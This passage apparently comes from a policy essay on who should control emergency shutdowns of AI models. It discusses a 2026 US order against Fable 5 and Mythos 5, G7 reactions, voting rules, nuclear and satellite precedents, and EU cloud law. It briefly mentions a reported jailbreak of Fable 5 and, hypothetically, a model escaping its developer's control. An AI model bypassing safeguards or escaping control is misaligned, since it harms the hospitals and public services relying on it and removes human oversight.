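The companies that build models face more competition. Stanford's AI Index credits American organisations with 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones with 35, while no other country had more than eight (National Law Review). These counts are by country, but several companies compete within each of the two leading countries. When Fable 5 went offline, its users could turn to OpenAI or Moonshot. But nearly all these developers rely on the same few suppliers of chips and cloud services, so competition among models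 gives customers little protection if one of those suppliers cuts off access.

Licensing could reduce the number of companies further. If a licence cost $20 million a year in audits, guards and secure buildings (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of it on the licence. A rival with $100 million would spend 20 per cent and might give up.

### Allied reactions to the June order

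The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and India, had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in energy, water, health and telephone systems.

President Macron told the summit that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", because nobody would buy American AI that might go off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi raised the same worry and asked for democracies to have unrestricted access.

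Others wanted to depend less on the United States. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Canada had promised the week before to build alliances that would give Canadians a choice of AI tools.

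These statements came from politicians with voters to persuade, and Carns gave no evidence that any patient suffered. The chief executives of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, who also warned about dependence, sell alternatives. Still, their complaint doesn't depend on whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order, because the governments whose hospitals and water companies lost access to the model had no part in the decision.

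Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders at lunch, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He wanted democratic governments to make the rules, but several governments at the table had just seen one of them decide for all the others.

### How votes turn into power

Suppose three countries create a body that can order a model stopped in all of them, and each country's share of the votes equals its share of their combined compute. In this hypothetical example, the country with the most compute has 75 per cent of the votes, and the other two have 15 and 10 per cent.

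Under a simple majority, the largest country, with 75 per cent of the vote, decides alone. If a decision needs 80 per cent, the largest country needs a partner. Either of the others is enough, since even the smallest brings the total to 85, so the country with 15 per cent has no more influence than the one with 10. If a decision needs 90 per cent, the smallest country's vote never matters, because the other two reach the threshold without it.

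The 80 per cent rule prevents the largest country from imposing an order by itself. It also lets that country block any order against its own companies, because the other two have only 25 per cent between them.

The members could also require a majority of states. With three members this adds nothing to the 80 per cent rule, since any group that reaches 80 per cent already contains two of the three. It would matter in a larger body. If ten small countries with 1 per cent each replaced the country with 10 per cent, there would be twelve members, and under the 80 per cent rule alone the two largest could bind them all. If a decision also needed seven states, the two largest would have to persuade five of the small ones. This protection is weaker than it looks, because the largest could instead leave out the second-largest and win over six small countries, perhaps by offering them cheap chips.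 Together they would have 81 per cent and seven states.

Unlike either rule, a cap on votes can remove the largest country's veto. INTELSAT, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, limited each member of its board to 40 per cent of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. In the three-country example, this cap would cut the largest country's share from 75 to 40 per cent and raise the others to 32.5 and 27.5 per cent. Any two countries could then outvote the third. However, a country with three quarters of the compute has little reason to join a body in which the other two can shut down its data centres.

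The voting rule should therefore depend on the type of decision. A country could still order a short halt within its own borders without a vote, while an order that binds other members could require the support of members holding 80 per cent of the compute and of a majority of states. If extending the order required the same vote, it would lapse unless members reached those thresholds again, and no member could use a veto to keep it in force.

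### Nuclear bargains

Governments have tried to share control of a dangerous technology before. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a United Nations commission, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the nuclear rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

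The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto. It had good reason to expect to be outvoted without the veto, because most UN members then sided with the United States. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

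China would probably see an AI body the same way if American allies held most of its votes. Offering to end the veto is a small concession from a country that expects to be in the majority.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set openly unequal terms. Five states could keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, and committed all members to negotiate towards disarmament.

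Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped, along with American security guarantees and other pressures. But many members without weapons complain that the five members the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed and that exporters still withhold sensitive technology. In 2008 the main exporting countries allowed nuclear trade with India, which had built weapons and never joined the treaty, so members who had kept their promises could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

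The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had tested a device before 1967, so no country can qualify later. An AI agreement that let today's leading laboratories continue and barred everyone else would invite the same complaint about excluding newcomers. An AI licence should depend on security and test results that a newcomer could achieve.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections, also runs a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large reactor for roughly three years. A member that can't buy fuel elsewhere because of a political dispute may buy it from the bank if it meets the inspection rules. The fuel arrived in 2019, and no country is known to have used any, but a reserve can reassure buyers even if no one draws on it. Some developing countries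 had worried that the bank would become an excuse to deny them their own enrichment plants, so it doesn't require customers to give up the right to enrich uranium.

### INTELSAT

When INTELSAT began in 1964, the American company Comsat held about 61 per cent of it and managed the satellites. American manufacturers won most of the early contracts. By the Moon landing in July 1969, the system covered most of the inhabited world and gave satellite access to many countries that could not have afforded a satellite of their own.

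European members disliked American control. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each member's investment to its use of the network, introduced the cap on votes and phased out Comsat as manager. The American share had fallen to around a fifth by the late 1990s. INTELSAT became a private company in 2001, when commercial rivals were already common.

The United States also had power because it owned the rockets. France and West Germany needed American launches for their experimental Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, and Washington agreed only if they didn't use the satellites to compete with INTELSAT. That condition strengthened the European case for an independent rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Europe's votes in INTELSAT gave it little protection while the United States controlled the launches. An AI body could likewise divide its votes fairly and still leave every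 member dependent on American chips.

### Six ways to share access

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI modelled his proposal, Chips for Peace, on the nuclear bargain. The United States and its allies would regulate AI safety at home, share the benefits with countries that join, and keep dangerous AI from spreading. Their hold over the chip supply chain would give other countries a reason to cooperate. Frazier and colleagues report that O'Keefe thinks it unrealistic, and possibly immoral, to expect cooperation without offering something in return, though he is unsure what to offer. One suggestion is to build smaller data centres in member countries, where people could run models but not train the largest ones, and to adapt the models to local languages.

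That would help with emergencies too, because the local police could enter those data centres. O'Keefe admits that the nuclear comparison has limits. Uranium is used mainly for power and weapons, while people have chips in their phones and game consoles, so restricting who may own chips would be much more intrusive.

A joint international laboratory would go further. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one called MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it and share its results, while companies could still build narrower systems. The proposal would deliberately create a monopoly on developing advanced AI. An order to stop training it would then only have to reach one laboratory, but the laboratory's directors would have great power over any government that depended on its models.

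In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more modest plan called open global investment. Private companies would continue to build the most advanced AI, but people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Host governments would regulate the companies and promise not to seize foreigners' investments. A pension fund in Kenya could profit from an American laboratory's success, but its shares wouldn't let Kenya stop a dangerous model or keep the models in its hospitals running. People with no savings would gain only if their governments invested for them.

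The G7 leaders discussed a proposal closer to the problem of June. American officials and allies considered letting a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the restricted models (The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*). Supporters argued that the models could strengthen partners' defences against rivals such as China. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology's potential to be available to all countries (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)).

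The summit ended with a promise of closer coordination but no agreement on the scheme. Nine days later the United States restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations it had chosen itself. A negotiated scheme would be fairer if it published its entry conditions and let countries challenge a refusal. Without these safeguards, trusted partners would also risk losing access if they disagreed with Washington.

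Chavez's proposed rules for cutoffs would directly limit the American government's power. The grounds for cutting off an ally would include evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users and stealing model weights. Lesser steps, such as slowing the service, would come first. An order against a whole model would have to be no broader than needed to meet the danger. He suggests testing these terms in a US government programme that supports exports of American AI.

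Most of his listed grounds involve wrongdoing by the partner, but a hospital using a model that escapes its developer's control has done nothing wrong. Such cases would have to go through his faster emergency procedure, so the protection he offers allies depends heavily on how the United States defines an emergency.

### The European cloud proposal

The European Commission published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic. Cloud companies would have to meet one of the Act's four levels to sell to public bodies, as Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains. Level 1 requires infrastructure and customer data to be in the EU. Level 2 still allows foreign ownership, but the company must take measures to keep the service running and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls. Level 3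 requires European ownership, except for companies from approved countries, and level 4 allows no exception.

Article 18 requires an approved country to have "no measures in place" to compel a cloud provider to degrade or disrupt its service. Read literally, this would exclude any country with an AI emergency power over cloud companies, even one that had used the power only against models that were attacking hospitals. The EU would be excluding a partner for having a law that a joint emergency system needs. The article already accepts foreign sanctions that are legitimate under European or national law, and the EU could add a similar exception for emergency orders that a member state has agreed to recognise.

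The wording is also a problem for Chavez's view that binding American limits would give the Commission grounds to approve American providers, because the United States would still have the power even if it promised to use it rarely.

Most government work would fall outside the strictest levels. The Commission expects 70 per cent of government data to be at level 1, 20 per cent at level 2 and 9 per cent at level 3, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. American-owned companies could compete for about nine tenths of this work if auditors accept their level 2 measures. Irion (2026) argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to open the market. Critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory (European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026)). Both complaints can be right, because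 the law would shut foreign owners out of a small, sensitive part of the market and leave them most of the rest.

Two members of the European Parliament proposed changes in November. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* says these would extend the levels to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and health. Their draft would also set common European standards, because they fear that companies will otherwise seek the national label that is easiest to get. The draft isn't yet Parliament's position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

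The table compares the six proposals by who would benefit and what would happen to an emergency order.

| Proposal | Who gains | Who is left out | Effect on an emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members that receive chips and data centres | States that don't join | Local police can stop more copies; outsiders have fewer chips |
| Joint laboratory | Member states that share its results | Rival developers and non-members | One addressee for an order against training |
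| Open global investment | Anyone able to buy shares | People and states without money to invest | Little change; the company's home state keeps its power |
| Trusted partners | Chosen allies and companies | Everyone else | An order can spare partners, but the model keeps running there |
| Chavez's limits | Allies that accept security terms | Other countries | Slower and narrower, except in defined emergencies |
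| EU cloud proposal | European cloud companies; public bodies that fear a foreign cutoff | Foreign-owned companies at the top levels | The EU can reach more servers, the United States fewer |

### Checks on the people in charge

Whoever decides on a shutdown shouldn't profit from it. Comsat was both INTELSAT's largest owner and its manager, and a government that owns part of an AI company would have a similar conflict when deciding whether to stop a competitor. Those who supply the evidence can have the same conflict. Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 bypass, also develops its own models. Its findings may have been sound, but an independent laboratory should reproduce such evidence before an order lasts more than a few days.

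The European Commission has drafted rules that an AI body could borrow. An auditor must not have sold the cloud company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before it starts, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The draft also gives "all affected parties" the right to an effective judicial remedy against enforcement measures. The American bills mainly let the developer appeal, so a foreign hospital that loses its service would have to rely on the developer to do so. A joint body could let any member's health ministry bring a case and require an answer within 72 hours.

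Privileges need expiry dates, just as emergency orders do. INTELSAT regularly recalculated its ownership shares as members' use of the network changed. Votes based on compute would also need regular recalculation, or today's leaders would keep their votes after losing their lead. Licences to build advanced models should also end after a few years unless the laboratory qualifies again.

Hospitals and public services need a working substitute, which could come from a reserve similar to the nuclear fuel bank. Several states could keep servers in a country they all trust, loaded with an older model that has passed its safety tests. If one eight-chip server handles 100 conversations at once, as in the earlier illustration, serving 10,000 hospital staff at once would take 100 servers with 800 chips. A group of states could afford this, and it is far too little to train a leading model in secret.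 The host could still seize the reserve, so the states might prefer two smaller ones with different hosts.

Technical rules can create a monopoly by accident. If a law required location reporting and only Nvidia's program met the standard, every data centre would have to buy Nvidia chips. Governments should specify what a tool must prove and let any chipmaker supply one. They can also use their own purchases to help smaller companies survive. The EU proposal sets a goal of awarding at least 25 per cent of public cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized companies. It would also give bidders credit for European technology, but according to Inside Global Tech the suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, which will rarely outweigh a much better price.

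Competition law can deal with companies that governments have already let grow too large. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the Digital Markets Act's special duties, which are meant to keep dominant platforms open to rivals. It had not placed any cloud service under those duties by June 2026. Such cases take too long to help in an emergency, but they can make it easier for customers to change providers beforehand. Competition law can also hinder safety, because rival laboratories that agree to pause together may look like a cartel. Regulators could approve in advance a narrow agreement that covers testing and pauses but not prices or customers.

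### Are fewer laboratories safer?

Some people would accept a monopoly over advanced AI for the sake of safety. A few laboratories are easier to inspect and guard than many, and they have fewer rivals to race. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous accident each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 3 per cent with three laboratories and about 18 per cent with 20. If a single accident could kill millions of people, that difference matters more than higher prices or slower progress.

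The calculation assumes that a laboratory's own risk stays the same when its competitors disappear. That risk might fall because the laboratory would have more time for testing, or rise because customers couldn't leave and no rival would expose its mistakes. In June, Anthropic could test its claim about Fable 5 against models from OpenAI and Moonshot. Without other advanced models for comparison, outsiders would have had to rely more on the word of the company or the government.

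The calculation also leaves out deliberate abuse. Whoever controls the only advanced laboratory could use its models for surveillance, for cyberattacks or to stay in power after losing an election. A thief or spy would need to break into only one place. These risks are hard to put into numbers, but leaving them out makes a monopoly look safer than it is.

The case for having only a few laboratories is strongest for training runs that could produce a model nobody knows how to control. States could reasonably license a small number of sites for those runs, with entry rules that newcomers can meet and inspectors from several countries. The same argument doesn't justify having one cloud company serve every hospital, since most hospital software poses no such danger. It also doesn't justify letting one government make the final decision on shutdowns, because that government might refuse to stop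 its own laboratory.
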